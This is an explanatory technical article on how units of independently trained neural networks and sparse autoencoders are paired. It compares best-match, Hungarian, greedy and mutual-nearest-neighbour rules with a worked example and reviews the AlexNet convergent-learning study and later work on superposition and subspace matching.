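# One-to-one and many-to-one matching of units across neural networks

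## Rules for pairing the units of two networks

Two neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights usually end up about equally accurate. To test whether they also work the same way inside, researchers look for a counterpart in one network for each unit of the other, and report how well the pairs match. A unit is any single element that can be paired. In an ordinary layer, it is a neuron. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, it is a channel, the whole output map of one filter. In a sparse autoencoder, a tool described below, it is a feature.

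The reported share of matched units depends on both the networks and the pairing rule. Several rules are in use, and applying them to the same table of measurements can give shares anywhere from half to all of the units.

### Why the units need pairing

It would be convenient to compare unit 7 of one network with unit 7 of the other, but the numbering carries no information. A layer of $N$ units computes

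$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x+b_j),$$

where $x$ is the input, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and the bias of unit $j$, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $a_j$ holds the unit's outgoing weights. Suppose someone moves the units to new positions and each unit takes all its weights along. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) spells out, this only changes the order of the terms in a sum, so the function stays exactly the same. The observation is old: *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits it to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

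*Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (Uriot and Izzo, 2020) looks for a way to average the weights of two trained networks without ruining both. It counts $(n!)^D$ equivalent orderings of the units in a network with $D$ hidden layers of $n$ units. For one of the paper's networks, which has a single hidden layer of 512 units, that number has 1,167 digits. Training from a random start ends in one of these orderings, and nothing favours the one that another run reached.

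Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The scale of a ReLU unit is also arbitrary, because doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles the unit's values without changing the network's output. A fair comparison of units therefore has to ignore both their position, which pairing handles, and the size of their values, which the choice of similarity score handles.

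### From activations to a similarity matrix

A unit's activation is the number it puts out for a given input. Feed the same inputs to networks A and B, and every unit acquires a list of activations, its response profile. The usual score for two profiles is the Pearson correlation,

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i-\mu_i)(Y_j-\nu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j},$$

with $X_i$ the activation of unit $i$ in A, $Y_j$ that of unit $j$ in B, and $\mu_i,\nu_j$ and $\sigma_i,\tau_j$ their means and standard deviations. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, an early and much-copied study of the question, chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations. For convolutional layers they collected each channel's values over all positions in the image as well as over all images.

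Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after each has been scaled to length one. Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that if one subtracts the mean from each response profile before scaling it, the dot product is the Pearson correlation.

Studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly apply cosine to something other than response profiles. An SAE is a small extra model that learns to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it takes an activation vector $h$ with $d$ entries and computes

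$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $h$ into feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from those strengths. Each feature has one row of $W_{enc}$, its encoder vector, and one column of $W_{dec}$, its decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Two SAEs that describe the same layer of the same network have decoder vectors in the same $d$-dimensional space, so researchers can take cosines between them without running any inputs. For SAEs of different networks, the coordinates of the two spaces are unrelated, so researchers compare activations instead.

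SAE features have no natural order either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that shuffling the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way gives the same SAE, even though its weights look very different. SAE features can't be freely rescaled, because standard training recipes hold every decoder vector at length one.

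Either way, the result is a similarity matrix $S$ with a row for each unit of A and a column for each unit of B, where $s_{ij}$ is the score for unit $i$ of A and unit $j$ of B. Units that never activate must be removed before computing the correlations, because a constant profile has zero standard deviation and its correlation with any other profile is undefined. The pairing rules then choose entries from this matrix.

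### Four rules, one table

Take two layers of four units each, with these scores:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

A pair will count as a match if it scores at least 0.7.

The simplest rule is best match. Each unit of A takes its highest-scoring unit in B, whatever the other units of A have taken:

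$$m(i)=\arg\max_j s_{ij},\qquad \text{mean score}=\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i=1}^{N_A}\max_j s_{ij}.$$

Li and colleagues call this a semi-matching, a term from graph theory. Here A1 and A2 both match to B1, and A3 and A4 both match to B3. Each of these is a collision, in which two units of A have the same best match. All four scores clear the threshold, so the match rate is 4 of 4, and the mean score is 0.805. B2 and B4 are left unmatched.

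Best match can give different results in each direction. Matching from B to A takes the largest entry in each column, which pairs B1 and B2 with A1, B3 with A3, and B4 with A4 at only 0.20. The match rate drops to 3 of 4 and the mean to about 0.66, although the networks and scores are unchanged. Uriot and Izzo warn of this dependence on direction, which is easy to overlook in a paper that gives only one figure.

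A one-to-one assignment forbids collisions. Among all pairings that use no unit twice, it is the one with the highest total. For layers of equal size a pairing is a permutation $\pi$, and the rule reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{i\,\pi(i)}.$$

In the example, the winning pairing is A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 and A4–B4, with a total of 2.60 and a mean of 0.65. Three of the four pairs clear the threshold. A4 would have matched B3 quite well, but B3 is paired with A3, which leaves only B4 for A4.

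Greedy one-to-one matching also forbids collisions but does not optimise the total score. It pairs the two units with the highest score in the table, removes their row and column, and repeats until no units remain. It first pairs A1 with B1 at 0.90, then A3 with B3 at 0.75. B1 is no longer available for A2, so the method pairs A2 with B2 at 0.30, which leaves A4 with B4 at 0.20. The match rate is 2 of 4 and the mean score is about 0.54.

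Mutual nearest neighbours are pairs in which each unit is the other's best match:

$$j=\arg\max_{j'} s_{ij'}\quad\text{and}\quad i=\arg\max_{i'} s_{i'j}.$$

Only A1–B1 and A3–B3 are mutual best matches. A2's best match is B1, but B1's best match is A1. B4's best match is A4, but A4's best match is B3. Units without a mutual best match stay unpaired, so the match rate is 2 of 4.

| Rule | Pairs | Mean score | Match rate at 0.7 |
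|---|---|---|---|
| Best match, A to B | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B3, A4–B3 | 0.805 | 4 of 4 |
| Best match, B to A | B1–A1, B2–A1, B3–A3, B4–A4 | 0.66 | 3 of 4 |
| One-to-one assignment | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3, A4–B4 | 0.65 | 3 of 4 |
| Greedy one-to-one | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3, A4–B4 | 0.54 | 2 of 4 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B1, A3–B3 | 0.825, over two pairs | 2 of 4 |

These four cover most published comparisons, though variants exist, among them soft matching, which lets a unit divide its weight among several partners.

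"Greedy" has two meanings in this literature, so readers should check whether two units may share a partner. Li and colleagues call best match "row-wise greedy" because it chooses each row's maximum without regard to the other rows. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, use "greedy" for the exclusive procedure that starts from the highest pair in the table. The graph matching literature also uses it this way. *Seedless Graph Matching via Tail of Degree Distribution for Correlated Erdos-Renyi Graphs* (2019) offers picking the best entry and deleting its row and column as a simple substitute for the optimal assignment. In the example, the two "greedy" rules return 4 of 4 and 2 of 4, the highest and lowest figures in the table.

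### The Hungarian algorithm

Finding each unit's best match takes one pass over the table. The optimal assignment is harder to find, since $n$ units allow $n!$ pairings, which are too many to try beyond a dozen or so units. Kuhn's *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (1955) showed how to find the best pairing without trying them all. He named the method for the Hungarian mathematicians Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, whose earlier work contained the idea.

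Kuhn's algorithm, which he described in terms of people and jobs, gives every row $i$ an allowance $u_i$ and every column $j$ an allowance $v_j$, with $u_i+v_j\ge s_{ij}$ for every entry in the table. An assignment uses each row and each column exactly once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all the allowances. If the two are equal, the assignment has the highest possible total and the allowances have the lowest possible sum. The algorithm starts with large allowances and reduces their sum until it equals the total of some assignment.

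The algorithm can start by setting each row's allowance to that row's maximum and each column's allowance to zero. These allowances sum to the best-match total, 3.22 in the example, so the algorithm can begin from the best-match answer and work out how much the one-to-one requirement lowers that total.

The same procedure can run on the table itself. Munkres's restatement of 1957, *Assignment and Transportation Problems*, rests on the remark that subtracting a constant from a whole row or column does not change which assignment is best, because every assignment loses the same amount. Write each score as its shortfall from the row maximum:

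| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| A3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 |
| A4 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.52 |

The zeros mark the best matches. The two collisions appear as two zeros in column B1 and two in column B3, while columns B2 and B4 have none. Subtracting the smallest entry from each of these empty columns (0.10 from B2 and 0.52 from B4) creates new zeros at A1–B2 and A4–B4. A2's only zero is in B1 and A3's is in B3, so A1 must be matched with B2 and A4 with B4. This assignment is optimal, with a total of 3.22 − 0.10 − 0.52 = 2.60. Requiring exclusive matches therefore lowers the total by 0.62, mostly because no unit in A resembles B4.

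Larger tables seldom resolve this quickly. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes the remaining step, which starts by covering all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. By Kőnig's theorem, the number of lines equals the largest number of zeros that share no row or column, so fewer than $n$ lines means that no complete assignment exists yet. In that case, the procedure subtracts the smallest uncovered entry from every uncovered entry, adds it to every entry where two lines cross, and covers the zeros again. Each round creates a new zero or makes it possible to rearrange the old ones.

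The computation needed for the Hungarian method grows with the cube of the number of units, so doubling the size of a layer multiplies it by eight. Goldberg and Kennedy (1995) give the bound as $O(n(m+n\log n))$ for a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ possible pairs. In a full similarity matrix every pair is possible, so $m$ is of order $n^2$ and the bound is $O(n^3)$.

The extra computation needed for an exact assignment hardly matters for ordinary layers. Uriot and Izzo give the complexity of the whole procedure as $np^2+p^3$ for $n$ inputs and $p$ units, where the first term is for computing the correlations. There are normally more inputs than units, so filling in the table of correlations takes longer than choosing pairs from it. The extra computation matters more for SAEs because they have so many features. A dictionary of 16,384 features gives a table of 268 million entries, and $p^3$ is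 about 4.4 trillion. At 131,072 features, the table alone would fill some 69 gigabytes at four bytes an entry. Best match can process the table a few rows at a time and discard each row, whereas an exact assignment needs access to the whole table throughout. Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared dozens of SAEs with one another, chose best match partly because it takes less computation.

The running time of greedy one-to-one matching falls in between. The 2019 graph-matching paper also gives it as order $n^3$, which is right if the algorithm searches the whole remaining table again for each pair. Sorting all the entries once at the start reduces it to order $n^2\log n$.

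When the two layers differ in size, the matrix is rectangular. One can pad the smaller side with dummy units that all have the same bad score, run the square algorithm, and discard the pairs that contain a dummy. Modern software doesn't need the padding. The assignment routine in SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, uses an algorithm built for rectangular matrices. (It minimises by default, so running it on similarities without setting the option to maximise returns the worst pairing, which has a mean of 0.125 in the example.) Both methods produce as many pairs as the smaller layer has units and leave the surplus units of the larger layer unmatched. Kutomanov's layer score, for example, doesn't penalise these unmatched units, because it averages only over the pairs. If A is the larger layer, the surplus limits the match rate. With 4,000 units in A and 1,000 in the other layer,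 the rate cannot exceed 25%.

Some papers relax the rule even when the two sets of units are the same size. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) allows each feature at most one partner and counts negative cosines as zero, so a feature with no similar counterpart doesn't lower the total.

### What holds for every table

Some of the ordering in the example is an accident of its numbers, and some of it is guaranteed.

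Best match never totals less than a one-to-one pairing. For any permutation $\pi$ and any row $i$, the entry $s_{i\pi(i)}$ is one of the entries in row $i$, so it cannot exceed the row's maximum. Adding up over the rows gives

$$\sum_i s_{i\,\pi(i)}\ \le\ \sum_i \max_j s_{ij}.$$

The same argument applies to columns when the layers are of equal size, so the assignment total is at most the smaller of the two best-match totals. In the example, the assignment total is 2.60, and the best-match totals are 2.65 from B to A and 3.22 from A to B. The two best-match totals differ by 0.57, which is nearly all of the 0.62 gap between the A-to-B total and the assignment total.

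The same inequality holds for match rates. If a unit's exclusive partner clears the threshold, its best match does too. So at a given threshold, no rule in the table matches a larger share of A's units than best match from A to B does.

The difference comes only from collisions, where two or more units of A share a best match. Without collisions, best match is itself a permutation and reaches the upper bound, so it is the optimal assignment. Leaving ties aside, greedy one-to-one matching finds the same assignment, because removing a matched pair never removes another row's maximum. Mutual nearest neighbours can still score lower. For example, if the rows are (0.90, 0.80) and (0.10, 0.50), A1's best match is B1 and A2's is B2, but B2's best match is A1, so only one pair is mutual.

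The number of collisions can differ from the number of matches lost. The example has two collisions, but the assignment loses only one match because B2 is a good second choice for A1.

With no ties, greedy one-to-one matching keeps every mutual pair. If A$_i$ and B$_j$ are each other's best match, their score $s_{ij}$ is the highest in row $i$ and column $j$. The procedure always takes the highest entry whose units are both free, so it pairs A$_i$ with B$_j$ before it can pair either with another unit. Greedy matching therefore has a match rate at least as high as that of mutual nearest neighbours at every threshold.

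If no score is negative, greedy matching achieves at least half of the optimal total score. Each pair it picks rules out at most two pairs of the optimal assignment, one in the same row and one in the same column. Neither of those can score higher than the picked pair, because greedy matching would have picked it first.

The Hungarian assignment has the best total similarity, but it can split mutual pairs. In the example it separates A1 and B1, the two most similar units in the table. Moving A1 from B1 to B2 lowers A1's similarity to its partner by 0.10 but raises A2's from 0.30 to 0.85. This greatly improves the total, but it is doubtful that B2 is the unit that corresponds to A1, since the two would not be paired if A2 were absent. A mutual pair is stronger evidence that a particular unit of one network reappears as a particular unit of the other.

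The Hungarian assignment can match fewer units than mutual nearest neighbours do. For example, unit A1 might have similarities of 0.75 and 0.69 with B1 and B2, while A2 has similarities of 0.68 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.7, mutual nearest neighbours matches A1 with B1. The assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 because their total similarity is 1.37, compared with 0.85 for the alternative, but both pairs fall below the threshold, so it returns no match. Borobia and colleagues chose mutual nearest neighbours as their main measure because they considered it the most conservative. It is the most conservative of the three they computed (best match, mutual nearest neighbours and greedy one-to-one), but it might not have been if they had included the Hungarian assignment.

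None of this settles which rule is right, and the standard argument for one-to-one matching is weaker than it looks. Paulo and Belrose motivate the assignment with a shuffled copy of an SAE, which a good method should treat as identical to the original. The Hungarian algorithm passes this test, but so does every other rule here, as long as no two features in the SAE coincide, because each feature matches its own copy with a cosine similarity of exactly one.

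The rules give different results when a layer contains duplicate units. Suppose layer A consists of four near-copies of one unit, and layer B contains that unit once, plus three unrelated ones. Best match from A to B gives 4 of 4, while any exclusive rule gives 1 of 4. Both figures are correct, because everything A has learned is present somewhere in B, but the two layers are very different collections. Best match suits questions about single units, such as whether a given feature reappears, and a unit's score does not change when other units of A are added or removed. Gerasimov and colleagues needed that property because they wanted a separate probability of reappearance for each feature. An assignment suits questions about whole layers, or tasks such as averaging weights, which require exactly one unit in each position.

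### Mean score and match rate

Studies summarise a pairing by its mean score, which is the average similarity over all pairs, or by its match rate, which is the share of A's units whose similarity to their partner is above a stated threshold. Two pairings with the same mean score can have different match rates. For example, four pairs at 0.69 have the same mean as three pairs at 0.90 and one at 0.06, but with a threshold of 0.7 the first pairing has a match rate of zero and the second has a match rate of 75%.

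Paulo and Belrose report both an average similarity and a match rate. Their alignment score is the average cosine after the Hungarian assignment. For their share of common features, they run one assignment on the encoder vectors and another on the decoder vectors, and they count a feature only if both assignments give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. This share will be lower than a match rate computed from decoder vectors alone, whichever pairing rule that rate uses.

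The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total score, and hence the mean, but not the match rate, as the two-by-two table showed. To get the largest number of exclusive matches, one would first replace each score with 1 if it clears the threshold and 0 if it does not. Kuhn treated that case separately, as the problem of filling as many jobs as possible with people who qualify for them. Studies of networks generally run the assignment on the raw scores and apply the threshold afterwards, so their match rates may be somewhat lower than the highest rate a one-to-one pairing could reach.

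Means under mutual nearest neighbours need particular care because the rule leaves out units without a mutual partner. In the example, the two mutual pairs average 0.825, while best match averages 0.805 over all four units of A. The mutual mean is higher because it excludes the two units that would have lowered it. Over the same units, the best-match total is never lower than that of another rule. The match rate for mutual nearest neighbours still has all four units of A in the denominator, so it can be compared with the other rules' rates.

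Match rates depend on the threshold, and so does the gap between the rules. At 0.7, best match gives four matches and the assignment gives three. At 0.78 both give two, and at 0.2 both give four. A threshold of 0.7 is common in work on SAEs, but it is a convention, and Borobia and colleagues report results at five values from 0.5 to 0.9. Whether a match rate is high at a given threshold depends on the rate the same rule gives for two unrelated networks, and that baseline differs between rules.

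## AlexNet in 2015: the same layers paired under two rules

In *Convergent Learning*, Li and colleagues used both best match and one-to-one assignment to pair units in the same layers of the same networks, so their results show the effect of the choice of rule.

### Four copies of AlexNet

The networks were modified copies of AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. The original split its channels between two graphics cards, so in some layers a channel received input from only half of the channels in the layer below. Li and colleagues removed this split because they wanted any grouping of units to come from training, not the hardware. They trained four networks, Net1 to Net4, from different random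 starting weights. The networks' top-ranked label was correct for 58.65% to 58.84% of the validation images, compared with 59.3% for the original.

Within each layer, they correlated every channel of one network with every channel of the other over the ImageNet validation set. A conv1 channel is a map of 55 by 55 positions, so each image gives 3,025 values per channel. In conv3 to conv5, the maps are 13 by 13, so each image gives 169. The networks have the same number of channels in each layer, so a one-to-one assignment leaves no channel out.

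Correlation ignores the size of activations, so it can match similar units whose average activations differ widely. One conv2 unit in Net1 that responds to horizontal lines has an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 average about 27. However, correlation can miss nonlinear relationships. Mutual information captures relationships of any shape by measuring how much knowing one unit's value reduces uncertainty about another's. Repeating the pairing with mutual information left seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 unchanged.

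### What each rule returned

Most units had the same partner under best match and under the assignment, and this was most common among units with high correlations. In the best-matched pairs, the image patches that most activate each unit look nearly identical. Where the partners differed, the assigned one was often much worse than the best match. Even the best matches in conv1 had correlations ranging from near 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart in the other network.

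Li and colleagues also counted the units of Net1 that have no match in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The table gives the share of these unmatched units, along with the approximate number of units and the match rate that each share implies.

| Layer | Units | No match above 0.5 | Number of such units | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 | 83% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 | 63% |
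| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 | 37% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 | 8% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 | 25% |

These figures appear in a passage about one-to-one matching, but they count units with no match above 0.5 anywhere in Net2, so they describe best matches. A unit's partner under the one-to-one assignment can't be a closer match than its best match, so at least 17% of conv1 units and at least 92% of conv4 units lack a partner above 0.5 under that assignment. Li and colleagues give no separate shares for the assignment, so the true figures could be higher.

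Only about 31 of the 384 units in conv4 clear the threshold under best match, so switching to an exclusive rule can lower the match rate by at most 8 percentage points. Whichever rule is used, few conv4 units have counterparts. An exclusive rule could lower the rate much more in conv1, although the two rules agreed on most units there.

The paper lists conv1 and conv5 as the layers with the highest matches in one sentence, but groups conv5 with the less convergent layers in the next. The first sentence also seems inconsistent with the table, where conv5 does worse than conv2 and conv3.

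Li and colleagues also mistakenly write that the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm (1973) can find the assignment. That algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs that share no unit, but it works on graphs without weights, so it ignores how good each pair is. In a full correlation matrix every pair is allowed, so all $n!$ complete pairings are equally large and the algorithm could return any of them. Maximising the sum of the correlations requires a weighted method such as the Hungarian algorithm.

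Probably only the algorithm's name is wrong, because the paired correlations were high for many units, which an arbitrary pairing would not achieve. If run on only the pairs that correlate above 0.5, Hopcroft–Karp would find the largest number of units in each layer that can have exclusive partners above that threshold. The paper does not report these figures.

### Six face filters against five

Li and colleagues suggest that where the rules disagree, the assigned partner is so much worse because the two networks may devote different numbers of units to the same thing. Suppose Net1 has six filters for human faces, and Net2 covers the same range of faces with five. The assignment can give good partners to only five of Net1's filters. The sixth gets a leftover filter that may have nothing to do with faces, even though Net2 represents everything the sixth filter responds to.

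They offered this as a hypothesis, but part of it is true by definition, since the two rules can disagree only if there are collisions. The cause of the collisions is an open question. Two face filters may have the same best match because both closely resemble it. Two unusual units with little in common may also share a best match, at a correlation of 0.3 each, because nothing in Net2 resembles either of them, and a collision like that doesn't fit the face example.

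In this simple form, the hypothesis also can't explain the units in the table, whose best matches were poor even when several units could share a partner. A broader version might explain them. If both networks cover the same range of faces but divide it up differently, a unit may have no good single partner even though a combination of several units reproduces it well.

### Predicting a unit from a few others

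To look for such combinations, Li and colleagues trained what they call a mapping layer, which predicts each unit of one network as a weighted sum of units of the other. With $X$ and $Y$ as the activations of the two networks, it looks for weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|.$$

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so each prediction uses fewer units when $\lambda$ is larger. One unit may help to predict any number of others, so a surplus face filter does not worsen the match under this rule.

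In conv1, most of the weights were zero with a penalty of $10^{-3}$, but the prediction error was only 0.172, compared with 0.170 without a penalty. With a somewhat heavier penalty, each prediction used 4.7 units on average and the error rose to 0.235. In conv2, predictions used 2.5 units on average, with an error of 0.392 compared with 0.372 without a penalty.

These errors are hard to interpret without a baseline. In the paper's figures, the error is close to 0.5 in every layer under the heaviest penalty, which should leave hardly any weights, so 0.5 is presumably the error of a model that ignores its input. Dividing the best mapping layer's error by 0.5 gives a rough estimate of the share of the units' variance that the layer fails to predict.

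| Layer | Lowest error | Error under heaviest penalty | Variance predicted, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.162 | 0.517 | 69% |
| conv2 | 0.337 | 0.514 | 34% |
| conv3 | 0.383 | 0.496 | 23% |
| conv4 | 0.423 | 0.488 | 13% |
| conv5 | 0.436 | 0.477 | 9% |

On this scale, the conv1 model with 4.7 source units predicts about 55% of the variance. A single partner with correlation $r$ predicts $r^2$ of a unit's variance, so it would need a correlation of about 0.74 to do as well. The conv2 model with 2.5 source units predicts about 24%, which a single partner would match with a correlation of 0.49, and most conv2 units already had a best match above 0.5. The results therefore support the broader hypothesis in conv1, but show little sign in conv2 that a few units together predict variance that a single partner does not.

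The estimates are probably somewhat low. The penalty shrinks the weights it doesn't remove. In every layer, the error was also higher with no penalty than with a light one, which suggests that training stopped too early.

For conv3 to conv5, the predictions were poor even without a penalty. Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why, and they did not analyze those layers further. The networks may have learned different things there, or the fitting may have gone wrong. Either way, the hypothesis remains untested in the layers where most units lack a match. A more direct test would check whether the mapping layer accurately predicts the units that lose their best match under the assignment, but the paper does not report this test.

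Clustering gives better evidence that the two networks can have different numbers of units for the same feature. The paper applies spectral clustering, a standard method, to the correlations within and between Net1 and Net2, grouping units that correlate with one another whichever network they belong to. One cluster has four units from Net1 and three from Net2, all of which respond to green objects. One-to-one matching within this cluster alone would leave one of Net1's units without a partner, as in the face example. Another cluster, for red and magenta objects, has three units from each network, and some clusters contain units from only one network. The paper gives examples of unequal numbers but no tally, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two rules they explain.

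### Units that mix several features

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, propose a different reason for poor matches that applies equally to best match and the assignment. They start from superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units because each unit responds to several features.

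Suppose the features are uncorrelated, a unit of B responds equally to three of them, and a unit of A responds to just one of the three. The correlation between the two units is then $1/\sqrt{3}\approx 0.58$. If the unit of B responds equally to $n$ features, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four. At the threshold used for AlexNet, a unit that responds equally to four or more features would have no match among units that each respond to a single feature.

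Units can also match poorly when both networks mix features to the same degree. Suppose A's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while B's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each unit shares one of its two features with its best partner, so their correlation is 0.5. No unit has a better match under any rule, even though the two layers represent the same features.

Longon and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network was trained to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Almost no unit combined the features shared by both networks in a way that closely matched a unit in the other network. They then trained an SAE on each network and compared the SAE features using soft matching, a relative of the one-to-one assignment. The score rose sharply for networks of 16 and 32 units but fell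 for networks of 8 units, which had few features in common. Because a larger and sparser set of features might raise the score by itself, they used SAEs with random weights as a control. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet showed similar increases in their deep layers.

Superposition, in which a single unit mixes several features, fits the AlexNet results at least as well as surplus face filters do. Predicting such a unit takes several units of the other network, as in conv1, and the mixing also weakens its best single match. However, the evidence for superposition comes from other networks.

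### The missing chance level

None of the AlexNet percentages is reported with a chance level. The supplement to *Convergent Learning* contains more plots of activations and pairings, the spectral clustering, and a comparison of average activations, but no baseline such as untrained networks or shuffled images.

Sampling noise is a minor concern, because each correlation is computed over tens of thousands of images and unrelated channels would come out close to zero. The larger concern is that both networks receive the same images, so two channels can correlate just because both respond to bright or high-contrast patches. Filters with random weights can do that too, so it is unclear how much of conv1's 83% match rate is due to learning. If the chance level also falls from layer to layer, part of the decline from conv1 to conv4 may have little to do with what the networks learned. The low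 rate in conv4 is safer to interpret, since subtracting a chance level could only lower it.

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) provides two baselines for newer convolutional networks. One is a pair of untrained networks, which generally scored lower than trained pairs. Under Procrustes alignment, which can rotate one network's activations before comparing them with the other's, training raised the average score by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half, so untrained networks reached about two fifths of the trained score in early layers and about a sixth in later ones. These figures are not for one-to-one pairing, but they support the suspicion that the chance level falls with depth.

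For the other baseline, Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network's activations, which preserves all the information in the layer but turns each unit into a random mixture of the original ones. The one-to-one score nearly always fell, which suggests that the original units are more alike across networks than such mixtures are. In ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, the average correlation between assigned partners ranged from 0.202 to 0.721 across layers before the rotation and from 0.154 to 0.581 after it. In VGG19, an older design, it ranged from 0.292 to 0.799 before and from 0.171 to 0.562 after.

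So individual units of convolutional networks match one another better than random mixtures of units do, which supports the main claim of the AlexNet study. But in some layers the random mixtures also had an average correlation above 0.5 with their assigned partners, so a correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence that two units have learned the same feature.

In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, rotation made no significant difference. Kapoor and colleagues think ReLU may explain the contrast. ReLU outputs are never negative, and only rotations that do nothing but reorder the units are guaranteed to keep them that way. Vision transformers use a smoother function that allows some negative values, so their units may have no preferred directions that recur across training runs.

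### Matching groups with groups

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), including Hopcroft from the AlexNet study, explored whether groups of units might correspond where single units do not. The paper replaces the AlexNet study's separate techniques with one definition that covers single units and groups of any size.

Write $z_x$ for the list of activations of unit $x$ over all inputs, and $\mathrm{span}(z_Y)$ for everything that weighted sums of the units in a group $Y$ can produce. A group $X$ from one network and a group $Y$ from the other form a match with tolerance $\epsilon$ if

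$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_x,\mathrm{span}(z_Y)\big)\le\epsilon\lVert z_x\rVert\ \text{ for every } x\in X,$$

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_y,\mathrm{span}(z_X)\big)\le\epsilon\lVert z_y\rVert\ \text{ for every } y\in Y.$$

Each group can reproduce every unit of the other, to within the tolerance, as a weighted sum of its own units. The definition uses weighted sums because the next layer also computes weighted sums of its inputs. If the two groups have the same span, the next layer can get the same information from either.

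Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one, called the maximum match. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the units of both layers and repeatedly deletes any unit that the other side cannot reproduce, until no such units remain.

A simple match is a match that cannot be built by combining smaller matches. Wang and colleagues prove that every match is a combination of simple ones. Suppose one network has two units with activations $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$, and another has two with $y_1=(1,0)$ and $y_2=(1,1)$. With a small tolerance, $x_1$ and $y_1$ form a simple match, while $x_2$ and $y_2$ do not match each other. All four units together do form a match, because $y_2$ is $x_1+x_2$ and $x_2$ is $y_2-y_1$. That match is also simple, since no smaller match contains $x_2$. The smaller the simple matches are, the more finely the two networks correspond,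 and if many have one unit on each side, the networks correspond unit by unit.

Under this definition, extra units in one network don't prevent a match. If six face filters in one network and five in the other can reproduce each other, all eleven form a match. With a tolerance of zero, this requires some redundancy among the six, because groups without redundancy must be equal in size to match exactly. If two units closely resemble the same unit in the other network, each forms a one-to-one simple match with it, so such collisions can't make these matches rare.

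They were still rare. Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each experiment, they trained five networks from different starting weights and compared every pair. Their overall measure was the share of all units in the two layers that belong to the maximum match. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, points out that this measure can also compare layers of different sizes.

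This share was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input, where both networks process the same images with small filters, and often near the output, where two accurate networks have to give similar answers. Even those layers had few small simple matches. Wang and colleagues concluded that almost no single units or small sets of units had learned similar representations in both networks. Their supplement shows a few exceptions from fully connected layers.

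A subspace match can be much more demanding than a match in the AlexNet study, so these results may not conflict with that study's finding that 83% of conv1 units had a match. For a single pair of units, a subspace match with tolerance $\epsilon$ requires an absolute cosine similarity of at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$. A tolerance of 0.5 requires a cosine of at least 0.87, and a pair with a cosine of 0.5 would count only if the tolerance were at least 0.87. The two sets of results are also not directly comparable because the networks differed and the cosines here were computed without subtracting the mean activations.

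Unlike the AlexNet study, this one included untrained networks. Two untrained networks showed some similarity to each other, which Wang and colleagues attribute to starting weights drawn from the same distribution. An untrained network and a trained one were much less similar.

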